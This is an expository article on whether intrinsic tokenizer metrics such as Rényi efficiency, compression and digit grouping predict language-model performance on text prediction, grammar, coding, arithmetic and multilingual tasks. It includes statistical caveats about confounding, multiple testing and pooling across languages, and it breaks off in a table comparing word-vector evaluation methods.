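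Real vocabularies also contain near-duplicates, which are tokens that differ only in capital letters, spaces or a plural ending, such as "now" and "Now". Schäfer and colleagues found that these made up 35 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary, 43 percent of GPT-4's and 46 percent of Claude 2.1's. Merging them made a model considerably worse, whereas it should have improved the model if they were as useless as the artificial copies. One likely reason is that a capital letter often marks the start of a sentence or a name, while a coin flip carries no information. So if an ordinary tokenizer scores well partly because it separates "now" from "Now", that doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the metric.

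So the reply is reasonable for a developer choosing among a few ordinary tokenizers that nobody built to score well on the metric, as long as the correlation comes from similar tokenizers and is strong enough for close comparisons.

The reply doesn't hold for a developer who optimizes the score. In the q + e example, q accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the scores of existing tokenizers, so if q and e are normally distributed, an average of 90 percent of a tokenizer's lead over the mean score reflects real quality. Suppose a program then generates thousands of variants by methods that raise the standard deviation of e from 1 to 9. Now q accounts for only 3² ÷ (3² + 9²) = 10 percent of the variance, and most of the highest-scoring variant's lead probably comes from e, even if nobody intended to cheat.

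Schmidt and colleagues raised Rényi efficiency by accident. They designed PathPiece to minimize the number of tokens, but token count and Rényi efficiency are closely correlated (−0.891 across the 54 models), so optimizing hard for one also distorted the other. Without word boundaries, PathPiece had the highest Rényi efficiency of the 18 designs and the lowest accuracy.

BPE also optimizes compression, but its fixed merges and the usual word boundaries limit how far it can go. PathPiece dropped some of these limits, and accuracy often fell where it did. Developers who design a tokenizer to improve a metric should therefore train matched models with the old and new tokenizers before relying on the improved score.

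## Matching the metric to the ability it should predict

Compression and evenness measure how efficiently a tokenizer encodes text. They don't measure whether it groups digits by thousands or keeps the parts of a program separate, which might matter more for arithmetic and coding. Meister built *TokEval* partly to test whether such abilities need their own metrics. Some structural metrics correlated with task scores, but the two clearest correlations probably had other causes.

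### Fourteen metrics and seven results

Meister compared 46 tokenizers with about 128,000 entries each. Two came from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, and the other 44 were new, built with five algorithms: BPE, UnigramLM, SuperBPE, parity-aware BPE and MinGram, a simplified relative of UnigramLM. The matched models had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on a mixture of about 37 percent English web pages, 33 percent text in 30 other languages, 16 percent mathematics and 14 percent code. According to *Tokenizer ablations*, the page where Meister released them, the models all trained on the same documents in the same order.

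These models could barely write programs. Even after further training that doubled their budget, the best of five solved 7 percent of the problems in MBPP, the test of short Python programs. So Meister trained a second set of models on 20 billion tokens, half mathematics and half code, using some of the same tokenizers.

The main analysis covers 29 tokenizers, 19 of which also have a model in the second set. It correlates 14 metrics with seven results: four versions of bits per byte, two grammar tests and MBPP. About five of these 98 correlations would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if no metric predicted anything. After Meister corrected for the number of tests, 20 were significant, 17 of them with bits per byte. The table shows five of the metrics, and asterisks mark significant correlations.

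| Metric | Bits per byte, 31 trained languages | English grammar (BLiMP) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | −0.80* | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Trigram entropy | −0.66* | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Compression rate | −0.51* | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Digit-boundary F1 | −0.41 | −0.51* | 0.21 |
| Syntax-tree alignment | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.61* |

Rényi efficiency and compression rate predict how well a model predicts text, but neither significantly predicts grammar or coding scores, and their correlations with grammar scores have the wrong sign. Syntax-tree alignment has the strongest relationship with coding scores, although it has none with text prediction.

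Developers of a much larger model, with 400 billion parameters, also found that better compression didn't improve task scores (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). They tried a SuperBPE tokenizer that needed about 29 percent fewer tokens for English, but in small-scale tests they could not reproduce the performance gains others had reported, so they used ordinary BPE.

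A correlation that isn't significant may still be real. With 19 tokenizers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.26 between compression and coding runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. Seed noise in the MBPP scores also weakens any measured correlation with them.

### When a correlation only separates two groups

Tokenizers with worse digit boundaries gave models with better grammar scores. The link is odd because choosing between "is" and "are" doesn't involve digits, and its direction is odd too. Grouping the 29 tokenizers explains this result.

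| Tokenizers | Number | Digit-boundary F1 | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnigramLM | 5 | 0.48 | 82.4–84.1 |
| BPE and variants, every digit separate | 3 | 0.48 | 81.1–82.1 |
| BPE, digits grouped from the right | 2 | 1.00 | 81.3–81.6 |
| All others | 19 | 0.63–0.67 | 80.4–82.3 |

The UnigramLM tokenizers learned no token with more than one digit, so they all have the same low digit score. Their models also have the five best grammar scores. But the three BPE-type tokenizers that separate every digit have the same digit score, and their models have ordinary grammar scores, so the high grammar scores must come from something else about UnigramLM. Among the 24 tokenizers that don't use UnigramLM, the correlation between digit score and grammar score, calculated from the published scores, is only about −0.1.

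Six invented tokenizers show how this happens:

| Tokenizer | Algorithm | Metric | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0.4 | 83 |
| B | X | 0.5 | 84 |
| C | X | 0.6 | 83 |
| D | Y | 0.7 | 80 |
| E | Y | 0.8 | 81 |
| F | Y | 0.9 | 80 |

Within each algorithm, the Pearson correlation between the metric and the score is zero. Across all six tokenizers it is −0.84, because algorithm X has lower metric values and higher scores than algorithm Y. Any other property that differs between X and Y would also correlate with the scores. Since the whole correlation comes from one difference between two algorithms, the six tokenizers provide less evidence than six independent ones would. A developer who uses Y and lowers the metric from 0.9 to 0.7 should expect no improvement.

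The difference between algorithms may still be real. In Yavuz and colleagues' study, the UnigramLM model also had the best BLiMP score among the billion-parameter English models. That could be a reason to try UnigramLM, but not to change how a BPE tokenizer splits numbers.

Rényi efficiency needs the same check, because the UnigramLM tokenizers have the lowest values and their models predict text poorly. Without them, the correlation calculated from Meister's published scores weakens only from −0.80 to about −0.7. But the 24 remaining tokenizers were not all built from the same text, and a few used only English or a mixture of English and code. Among the 15 built from the same balanced mixture, the correlation is about −0.3 (confidence interval about −0.7 to 0.3). Much of the −0.80 therefore comes from differences in algorithm and source text, so it is weak evidence of which of two BPE tokenizers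 built from the same text will be better.

### Line breaks and coding scores

The correlation between syntax-tree alignment and coding performance also reflects a difference between groups of tokenizers. A tokenizer's alignment depends heavily on its pre-tokenization rules, which also determine whether a token can join a punctuation mark to the line break after it. For example, the Python line `if x > 0:` ends with a colon and a line break. According to Meister and colleagues, GPT-4o's rules allow a single token for the two, while the rules modeled on Claude's keep them separate.

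Models whose tokenizers had at least one such joined token solved 7.5 percent of MBPP problems on average, compared with 22.6 percent for models whose tokenizers had none. Among the seven tokenizers that use GPT-4o's rules, the correlation between alignment and coding was −0.25 instead of 0.61. When Meister controlled for the number of vocabulary entries that contain a line break, in a slightly different set of tokenizers, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.26, which was not significant.

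Two MinGram tokenizers provide a more direct test because they differ only in whether a token may cross a line break. Their alignment is almost identical, but the model whose tokens could cross line breaks solved 1.6 percent of MBPP problems and the other solved 21.6 percent. This gap is slightly larger than seed noise would normally produce. Changing the rules for a UnigramLM tokenizer had a similar effect, with the model solving no problems under GPT-4o's rules and 22.2 percent under Claude's.

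The effect may be specific to MBPP. On HumanEval, another test of short Python programs, all the models with new tokenizers scored between 13.4 and 17.7 percent. The MinGram model whose tokens could cross line breaks scored slightly higher than the other MinGram model, 17.7 percent against 15.2. The MBPP prompts included three solved examples and the HumanEval prompts included none, so tokens that cross line breaks may interfere with the format of the test more than with programming itself.

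Meister also compared models on individual problems to see whether a model was more likely to solve a problem if its tokenizer split the text along syntactic boundaries. None of the 53 statistical fits showed a significant association.

Bits per byte on code predicted coding scores poorly too. The UnigramLM tokenizer with Claude's rules had the worst bits per byte on code, 0.403, but its model solved 22.2 percent of MBPP problems. A BPE tokenizer built from equal parts English and code had a better 0.380, but its model solved only 1.6 percent. A developer who validated a metric only against text prediction could choose the second tokenizer for a coding assistant.

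### Digits and arithmetic

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how the way a tokenizer splits numbers affects arithmetic. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. These models' tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, but the researchers added commas to make the groups start from the right, without retraining the models.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
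|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When digits are grouped into tokens from the right, the last tokens of the two numbers being added and of their sum all cover the hundreds, tens and units. When digits are grouped from the left, the last token covers only the units in the two numbers but both the tens and the units in their sum, so the model has to combine digits from different tokens. This happens whenever the sum is longer than both numbers, and in these cases GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of the problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong.

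Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped just because they are common in written numbers, or because they gave the model more tokens to compute with. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, and separators that grouped digits from the left did not help.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed how digits were grouped without adding any characters. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 1,000 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers. The model solved 36.5 percent with its usual grouping and 70.2 percent when digits were grouped from the right, although it had never seen numbers split that way in training.

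Both experiments changed the input to a trained model. Singh and Strouse called for training the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers, to learn which is best for training. Meister's second set of models comes close to this. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, the two BPE models that grouped digits from the right scored 23.4 and 22.4 percent, while their counterparts that grouped digits from the left scored 19.8 and 20.8 percent. But two other BPE models that grouped from the left, using Claude's rules, scored 22.7 and 23.0 percent, so the direction made no clear difference. One likely reason is that school problems mostly use short numbers, and both methods can keep a number of up to three digits whole.

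Developers still disagree about how to split numbers. Sirovatka and colleagues grouped digits from the right in their 400-billion-parameter model, citing Singh and Strouse. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen, PaLM and early Llama models use single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits.

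Experiments with small models favor single-digit tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse order so the model could work out the units first. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved versions of the models) for each method.

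| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3 |

They argue that the answer's tokens matter most because they determine the task the model has to learn. If the answer is one token, the model chooses among up to 1,000 numbers, and the training signal doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. With single digits, it makes three choices among ten and gets a separate correction for each. Their training curves support this, since models with the same kind of answer tokens learned at a similar pace. But the accuracies in the table don't show that the answer matters more, because using single digits on either side was enough to reach almost 99 percent.

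In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model learning arithmetic with two-digit numbers reached 90 percent accuracy 6.6 times sooner with single-digit tokens than with whole-number tokens. Tokens that cover more digits may be even worse. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit addition learned token vectors that reflected properties of the numbers, such as whether they were even, when each token covered three digits but not when one token covered the whole number.

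Digit-boundary F1 would lead a developer to the opposite choice, because it penalizes a tokenizer for separating the digits of a three-digit number. Meister based the metric on the benefits of grouping digits from the right, but the evidence for those benefits comes from models that already used three-digit groups. The experiments that favor single digits involved small models or simple sums, so they don't settle what is best for a large model. They do show that a metric designed to predict arithmetic ability can still reward a property that doesn't help with arithmetic.

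### Screening and selecting

Meister also tested whether the metrics could predict results for the two existing tokenizers, which were not used to fit the predictions. The four results were bits per byte on the training mixture, on the 31 trained languages and on code, and the MBPP score. Meister predicted each one using the single metric that had predicted it best among the new tokenizers.

The 90 percent intervals contained the actual result for six of the eight predictions. Both misses were for Llama 3's tokenizer. Fits with up to three metrics gave closer predictions for the new tokenizers, but their intervals were narrower and contained only four of the eight results.

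A prediction can fall inside its interval and still be useless for ranking. On the training mixture, the best single metric ranked Llama 3's tokenizer first among 40, but its model ranked 21st. The predicted score was about 0.711 bits per byte and the actual score was 0.720, only just inside the interval of about ±0.010. The 20 best new tokenizers are all within 0.007 of each other, so an error of 0.009 can change a tokenizer's rank by 20 places.

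Meister therefore recommends using the metrics to reject clearly unsuitable tokenizers, not to choose the best of the good ones. The typical error of these predictions is 0.0061 bits per byte. If the errors for two tokenizers are independent and normally distributed, the error in the predicted difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0086. A predicted difference of 0.020 then identifies the better tokenizer about 99 percent of the time, but a difference of 0.002 does so only about 59 percent.

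For a multilingual model, a developer can use compression to correctly rule out the BPE tokenizer built from English alone. The model using that tokenizer scored 1.201 bits per byte on the 31 languages, against 1.161 for the model whose tokenizer was built from the balanced mixture. But compression can't help a developer choose between grouping digits from the left and from the right, because the two balanced BPE tokenizers compress equally well. Their models scored 1.161 and 1.164.

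For coding, the metrics are hardly useful even for screening. The best single metric, syntax-tree alignment, had a typical error of 7.9 percentage points on MBPP, which gives a 90 percent interval of about 14 points either way, while actual scores ranged only from 0 to 25 percent. A developer building a coding model would do better to search the vocabulary for tokens that join punctuation to a line break, then train matched models with and without those tokens and compare them on several coding tests.

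## Checking the result in other languages, tasks and model families

A metric that correlates with quality in one set of models may not do so in others. In October 2026, Lopardo and colleagues published the broadest test of this so far, comparing 29 metrics with scores on 48 benchmarks in nine languages, using 159 models from three families. They found no metric that predicted performance consistently.

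Lopardo and colleagues used two existing families, the 14 TokSuite models and the 54 small English models of Schmidt and colleagues, of which 45 ran without errors. They trained the third family, VISTA, themselves. Each VISTA model covers one language and has a BPE or UnigramLM tokenizer with about 8,000 to 115,000 entries. The last column of the table gives the difference between the best and worst average scores within one language and, for VISTA, one model size.

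| Family | Models | Parameters | Languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14 | 1.3–2.3 billion | English, Chinese, Turkish, Farsi, Italian | 3.4–8.0 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 45 | 350 million | English | 5.0 |
| VISTA | 100 | 130 or 350 million | English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic, Vietnamese | 1.7–3.8 |

The choice of tokenizer affects performance, but BERT's tokenizer alone causes much of the gap between the best and worst models in TokSuite. The model that uses it averaged 44.3 percent in English, while the other 13 averaged between 48.3 and 52.3. It scored 36 percent on a test of analogies, where the next worst model scored 70. Across all five languages, this gap is 4.5 points. Without the BERT model, it is 2.6 points, calculated from the published scores.

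### Weak correlations overall

To get one correlation per metric, Lopardo and colleagues standardized the scores within each language and task and then pooled them. They also measured how much adding each metric improved a prediction based on model size alone. The last column gives this improvement in percentage points of explained variance.

| Metric | Correlation with scores | Added to model size |
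|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary entries that begin with a space | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Vocabulary entries used in later merges | 0.22 | 0.0 |
| MorphScore precision | −0.16 | 1.0 |
| MorphScore recall | −0.14 | 1.3 |
| Vocabulary utilization | −0.12 | 1.5 |
| Fertility (tokens per byte) | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Compression ratio (lines per token) | −0.01 | 0.6 |
| Rényi efficiency, order 2 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The strongest correlation, 0.27, explains about 7 percent of the variance in scores (0.27²). If the metric and the scores are normally distributed, a developer who picks whichever of two tokenizers has the higher value will get the better score about 59 percent of the time.

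Even this weak relationship mostly reflects model size. A larger vocabulary tends to have more entries that begin with a space, and it also gives the model more parameters. Size alone explained 10.9 percent of the variance, and adding the count of these entries raised that by only 0.2 percentage points. No pair of metrics explained more than 9 percent of the variance, and the second metric in a pair never added more than 4 percentage points.

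Many of the models were too weak to show differences, which is part of the problem. Half of the 159 have only 130 million parameters. On the Thai benchmarks, these models averaged between 26.2 and 28.1 percent, and guessing would give 26.4. When Lopardo and colleagues removed the tasks on which models mostly guessed, the strongest correlation fell to 0.23, and the number of significant metrics fell from 19 to 9. But they kept any task on which at least two models in each family beat chance, and with this many models, two could do so by luck.

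Very easy tasks cause the same difficulty. On MultiBLiMP, a multilingual grammar test, the TokSuite models all scored between 98.4 and 99.5 percent in English and between 97.3 and 98.3 percent in Italian, so there was almost no variation to predict. Lopardo and colleagues use this test to illustrate how unstable the correlations are, since the slope of the Zipf line has a correlation with the scores of −0.48 in English and 0.26 in Italian. But with 14 models, the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two correlations also overlap, running from about −0.81 to 0.07 and from −0.31 to 0.70.

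### A metric that worked in one family

The strongest single result came from the U-statistic, a metric that Lopardo and colleagues introduced. It measures whether a token's characters belong together and whether its edges fall at natural breaks. A token such as "e of" scores badly because it joins the end of one word to the next. A vocabulary with a high average score should therefore consist of natural units.

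In the TokSuite family, the average U-statistic correlated with performance at −0.85 in English and −0.58 in Turkish, more strongly than any earlier metric. Tokenizers with less natural units gave better models, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For the VISTA models, the correlation was not significant in any language and changed sign between languages.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the −0.85 correlation. With 13 tokenizers (the metric is undefined for ByT5's single bytes), an unrelated metric would produce a correlation that strong about twice in 10,000 attempts. But the TokSuite tokenizers differ in many ways, so the U-statistic may reflect some other property that correlates with it in this family. A developer who saw only the English TokSuite results would have found a strong correlation, though with the opposite sign to the one a plausible theory predicted, and could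 not have known that it would disappear elsewhere.

### What a large search finds by chance

A study that tests many metrics on many tasks will find some significant correlations even if every metric is useless. Testing 29 metrics on 20 tasks gives 580 correlations, and at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 29 of them (580 × 0.05) will be significant by chance.

The accidental correlations can also be strong. With 14 models and one average score, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of 29 independent, useless metrics will reach a correlation of 0.6 in either direction. Real metrics overlap, so 29 of them offer fewer independent chances. The overlap also makes false results come in groups. If compression happens to correlate with a task, fertility probably will too, and the second result may look like confirmation.

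Lopardo and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. Meister used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. For five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

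| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only the top result is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent. Four are significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant.

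Strict corrections can also hide useful metrics. With 14 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 to be significant in a single test. A Bonferroni correction for 580 tests raises that threshold to about 0.86, which few real metrics could meet. In a very large sample, however, a correlation can pass the correction and still be too weak to be useful. For example, a correlation of −0.04 was significant in Lopardo and colleagues' pooled analysis of thousands of scores.

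Testing a promising metric on a new family of models avoids both problems. If 29 metrics were significant by chance in one family, we would expect fewer than one of them to be significant in the same direction in another. A developer also needs to test only the few metrics that did well in the first family, so the correction can be mild.

### Pooling results from several languages

Combining languages can hide a relationship or reverse it. In this invented example, three tokenizers each encode text in two languages.

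| Tokenizer | Tokens per word, X | Bits per byte, X | Tokens per word, Y | Bits per byte, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.92 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.74 |

Within each language, the correlation between tokens per word and prediction error is 1. Pooling all six results changes it to −0.89, because language Y has longer words and is easier to predict. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would choose tokenizer C, which is the worst in both languages.

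Real languages differ in this way even when their tokenizers are comparable. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each from text in one language. Tokenizers with the same algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of source text still needed very different numbers of tokens for the same translated sentences. How often a language uses spaces explained about 16 percent of this variation at one vocabulary size. In Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, "They wanted to catch a walrus" is a single word with no spaces.

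Differences between languages can also shrink a pooled correlation toward zero. If the scores are standardized within each language but the metric is not, then

pooled correlation = correlation within a language × w ÷ √(w² + b²)

where w is the metric's standard deviation between tokenizers and b is its standard deviation between languages. If b is three times w, a correlation of 0.6 within every language becomes 0.19. Lopardo and colleagues describe standardizing the scores but not the metrics, so some of their pooled correlations may be too low for this reason. The average U-statistic, for instance, is about 2.4 in English, Italian and Turkish but 6.3 in Farsi and 6.5 in Chinese, and its pooled correlation is 0.00. This can't explain the whole result, because the correlations also varied when the researchers looked at one language and family at a time.

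#### Fertility in 31 languages

Meister avoided the problem by fitting a statistical model with a separate baseline for each language. Within a language, tokenizers with higher fertility gave worse models. An increase of one standard deviation in fertility was associated with 0.018 more bits per byte, the largest effect among the nine metrics tested this way.

Meister also averaged fertility and bits per byte over the 31 trained languages, which gave one pair of numbers per tokenizer. The correlation between these averages was only 0.22 and not significant. The next table compares both results with those for a larger set of 215 languages. Asterisks mark significant correlations between averages.

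| Metric | Median correlation within a trained language | Averages over 31 trained languages | Averages over 215 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 0.385 | 0.22 | −0.57* |
| Compression rate | −0.385 | −0.51* | 0.24 |
| Vocabulary utilization | −0.191 | −0.07 | 0.61* |

Meister suggests that the averages hide the relationship because some languages are much harder to predict than others. This can't be the main reason, because every tokenizer's average covers the same 31 languages, so a hard language raises all the averages alike. In the invented example, averaging X and Y first would restore the correlation of 1.

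A more likely cause is that fertility is very high in languages without spaces between words. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) reports a fertility in Thai of 53.9 for GPT-2's tokenizer and 10.9 for Gemma 2's, but between 1.4 and 1.7 in English for every tokenizer. Average fertility over many languages therefore depends mostly on a few of them. Compression rate, which Meister measured here in lines per token, doesn't have this problem. It predicts exactly as well as fertility within a language, but much better when both are averaged over languages.

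Meister repeated the analysis with MultiBLiMP scores in 24 languages. Five of the nine metrics had a statistically significant association with the scores, but compression rate was not one of them. A change of one standard deviation in any of the five was associated with a difference of at most 0.5 percentage points in score, and their median correlations within a language were all between −0.07 and 0.13. These effects are too small to be of much use in choosing a tokenizer.

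#### Languages absent from training

The relationship between fertility and bits per byte reverses when results are averaged over 215 languages, 184 of which were in neither the tokenizers' nor the models' training text. Meister attributes this to how tokenizers split unfamiliar text. A vocabulary built for a few languages breaks it into single bytes or very short pieces, and the model spreads its probability over many options. A broader vocabulary finds longer tokens that resemble those of the trained languages, and the model makes confident but wrong predictions, which bits per byte penalizes more than uncertain guesses.

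Two changes that made the tokenizer's vocabulary cover fewer languages support this explanation. Building a tokenizer from six languages instead of 30 lowered the average over the 215 languages by 0.0232 bits per byte, and building one mostly from English and code lowered it by 0.0153. In the main analysis, the six-language tokenizer also gave the lowest bits per byte on the training mixture, which is mostly English, but it did worse on the 31 trained languages, 25 of which were not used to build it. So the choice of test languages alone can decide which tokenizer scores best. A developer should test on the languages that the model will serve, weighted by how much they matter.

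The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a tokenizer treats languages, is even more sensitive to such choices. Its correlation with bits per byte across the 215 languages changed sign when Meister switched from translated sentences measured in lines to web documents measured in bytes. Across the 31 trained languages, the same switch raised the correlation from a non-significant 0.18 to a significant 0.62. Only the second result would lead a developer to conclude that unequal tokenizers harm the trained languages. Meister considers the measurement in lines more representative.

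A tokenizer that treats languages more equally doesn't necessarily give a better multilingual model. A parity-aware BPE tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient of any tokenizer, 0.017, but its model scored 1.186 bits per byte on the 31 languages, one of the worst results among the BPE tokenizers built from the balanced mixture. Meister suggests, but did not test, that the tokenizer gave many vocabulary entries to languages with little training text, so those entries rarely appeared in training.

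### Models that do better in well-tokenized languages

Chiu compared models that other developers had released and found much stronger relationships, but not in English, where the results for 22 models were no better than Lopardo and colleagues'. None of the 77 correlations between metrics and benchmarks was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The strongest was −0.38, between average fertility and a test of knowledge and reasoning, and it weakened to −0.26 after Chiu controlled for model size. English tokenizers are now so similar that there is little variation to measure.

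The strong results come from seven models tested on MMLU-ProX, a set of academic questions, in 11 languages. The best predictor was the single-token retention rate, the share of words a tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation in this rate was associated with a score 5.7 points higher. The relationship remained when Chiu left out any one language, or all three of Chinese, Japanese and Thai, where words are hard to count.

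Chiu's statistical model gives each language model its own baseline, whereas Meister's gives each language its own. The 5.7 points therefore mostly describe differences between languages within one model. A model does better in English, where its tokenizer keeps most words whole, than in Hindi, where it splits almost all of them. But a developer choosing a tokenizer needs to know whether one that kept more Hindi words whole would improve the model's Hindi. Chiu has only seven models per language for that comparison, and they also differ in many other ways.

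Languages with high retention rates also tend to have more training text, which improves a model regardless of its tokenizer. Chiu tried to control for this using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, and the effect fell from 5.7 to 4.3 points.

Another analysis used five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model that share a tokenizer. With ten times as many parameters, the score rose by 34.9 points in English, where the retention rate is 0.64, but by only 25.8 in Hindi, where it is 0.04. Across the 11 languages, retention rate had a correlation of 0.91 with this gain. It also had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of Wikipedia articles, but after Chiu controlled for articles, its correlation with the gain was still 0.78.

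These numbers could arise even if the tokenizer had no effect. Suppose the amount of training text has a correlation of 0.95 with both the retention rate and the gain, and a correlation of 0.81 with the number of Wikipedia articles. If nothing else connects them, the retention rate and the gain will have a correlation of 0.95² = 0.90, and each will have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77 with the number of articles. Controlling for articles then gives

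(0.95² − 0.77²) ÷ (1 − 0.77²) ≈ 0.76

This is close to Chiu's 0.78, because controlling for a rough measure of training text removes only part of the text's influence. Chiu acknowledges that the results are correlational and that differences in training text may partly explain them. The results are useful for predicting where an existing model will be weak, but they are not good evidence that changing its tokenizer would help.

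### Rényi efficiency and MorphScore across languages

Studies of Hindi and Marathi disagree about Rényi efficiency. Both languages use the Devanagari script, in which one visible character may consist of several Unicode characters. In *Comparative Analysis of the Intrinsic Metrics for Tokenizers*, Dwivedi and Gopalan (2026) tested a tokenizer based on visible characters and found that it did as well as popular tokenizers or better. They also report that Rényi efficiency was highly correlated with how well models answered questions.

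*MorphTok* (2025) found no stable relationship between Rényi efficiency and translation quality for Hindi and Marathi. It compared BPE with a version that adds a lookup step. From Hindi to Marathi, higher Rényi efficiency went with better translations for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but worse ones for 16,000. From Marathi to Hindi, the pattern was reversed. With so few tokenizers, this even split is about what chance would produce, so the results fail to confirm the metric but do not prove that its effect depends on vocabulary size.

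The task seems to matter too. In *Lexically Grounded Subword Segmentation* (2024), Rényi efficiency predicted how well models tagged parts of speech in most languages, but not Czech. In translation, its correlation with quality was mostly negative and varied widely between language pairs. Zouhar and colleagues' strong result for German and English is therefore a poor guide to other languages, even for translation.

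Evidence for MorphScore, which measures how well a tokenizer's cuts match the meaningful parts of words, is also mixed. Lopardo and colleagues cite seven papers that argue for splitting words along these boundaries and seven that found no benefit. In their own pooled data, all four versions of MorphScore had weak negative correlations with performance, from −0.05 to −0.16, so models whose tokenizers matched the boundaries better tended to perform slightly worse. MorphScore's precision and recall were among the few metrics that added at least one percentage point to a prediction from model size, but higher scores predicted worse performance.

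One possible reason is that higher MorphScores went with somewhat worse compression in Lopardo and colleagues' data, and the worse compression could offset any benefit of a higher score. But combining MorphScore with other metrics didn't give good predictions either. For Vietnamese, there weren't enough hand-divided words to compute MorphScore.

### How far the two largest studies disagree

Meister reports that some metrics correlate strongly with how well a model predicts text, measured in bits per byte (up to 0.80 in absolute value), while Lopardo and colleagues conclude that no metric is reliable. The studies differ mainly in the outcomes being predicted, since Lopardo and colleagues used mostly test scores and left perplexity out of their average. Software doesn't explain the disagreement, because they computed most of their metrics with Meister's toolkit.

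The two studies largely agree on test scores. In Meister's main analysis, trigram entropy was the only compression or entropy metric that significantly predicted a test score. Its correlation with the multilingual grammar test was 0.48. Lopardo and colleagues didn't include Meister's metrics for digits and code or use a coding benchmark, so their results are not evidence against metrics designed for digits or code.

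Meister's study was also more likely to find a clear result because it kept the model size, vocabulary size and training recipe the same. Lopardo and colleagues combined models that ranged from 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters, with vocabularies from 259 to about 256,000 entries. Combining such different models adds variation unrelated to how well a tokenizer splits text, but it also resembles the situation of a developer who wants to apply a published correlation to a different model.

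Neither study tests whether the correlations with bits per byte hold across model families. Researchers could test this by measuring bits per byte for the 159 existing models, separately for each language, family and model size. If Rényi efficiency or compression still predicted the results, a developer could use it with more confidence to reject tokenizers for a new model, though not to predict the model's test scores.

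## The same test applied to word vectors, reward models and sparse autoencoders

Developers also use metrics that take little compute to judge word vectors, reward models and sparse autoencoders. Researchers have tested whether several of these metrics predict downstream performance, as they have for tokenizer metrics. Some predicted certain results well and others poorly.

### Word vectors and human similarity ratings

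A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word. An algorithm learns the vectors from a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. In the 2010s, developers often trained one set of vectors and used it as input to several other programs, such as one that labels nouns and verbs. Retraining every program for each candidate set was slow, so they looked for a proxy.

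The usual proxy was human similarity ratings. People rate how similar the words in each pair are, and the developer computes the cosine between the two vectors:

cosine = sum of the products of matching entries ÷ product of the vectors' lengths

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The metric is the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the human ratings. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) says the metric became popular because it was fast and took little computation, and because there was no standard test on real tasks.

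Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared six ways of making word vectors from Wikipedia text. They ran 14 intrinsic tests, including similarity ratings and analogies, and then used the vectors in two tasks, deciding whether a film review was positive and finding noun phrases in sentences.

| Method | Average of intrinsic tests | Film reviews (F1) | Noun phrases (F1) |
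|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 58.6 | 75.78 | 93.93 |
| GloVe | 53.4 | 74.87 | 93.93 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 75.02 | 94.09 |
| C&W | 43.0 | 72.37 | 94.12 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 69.45 | 93.96 |
| Random projection | 16.2 | 62.95 | 93.90 |

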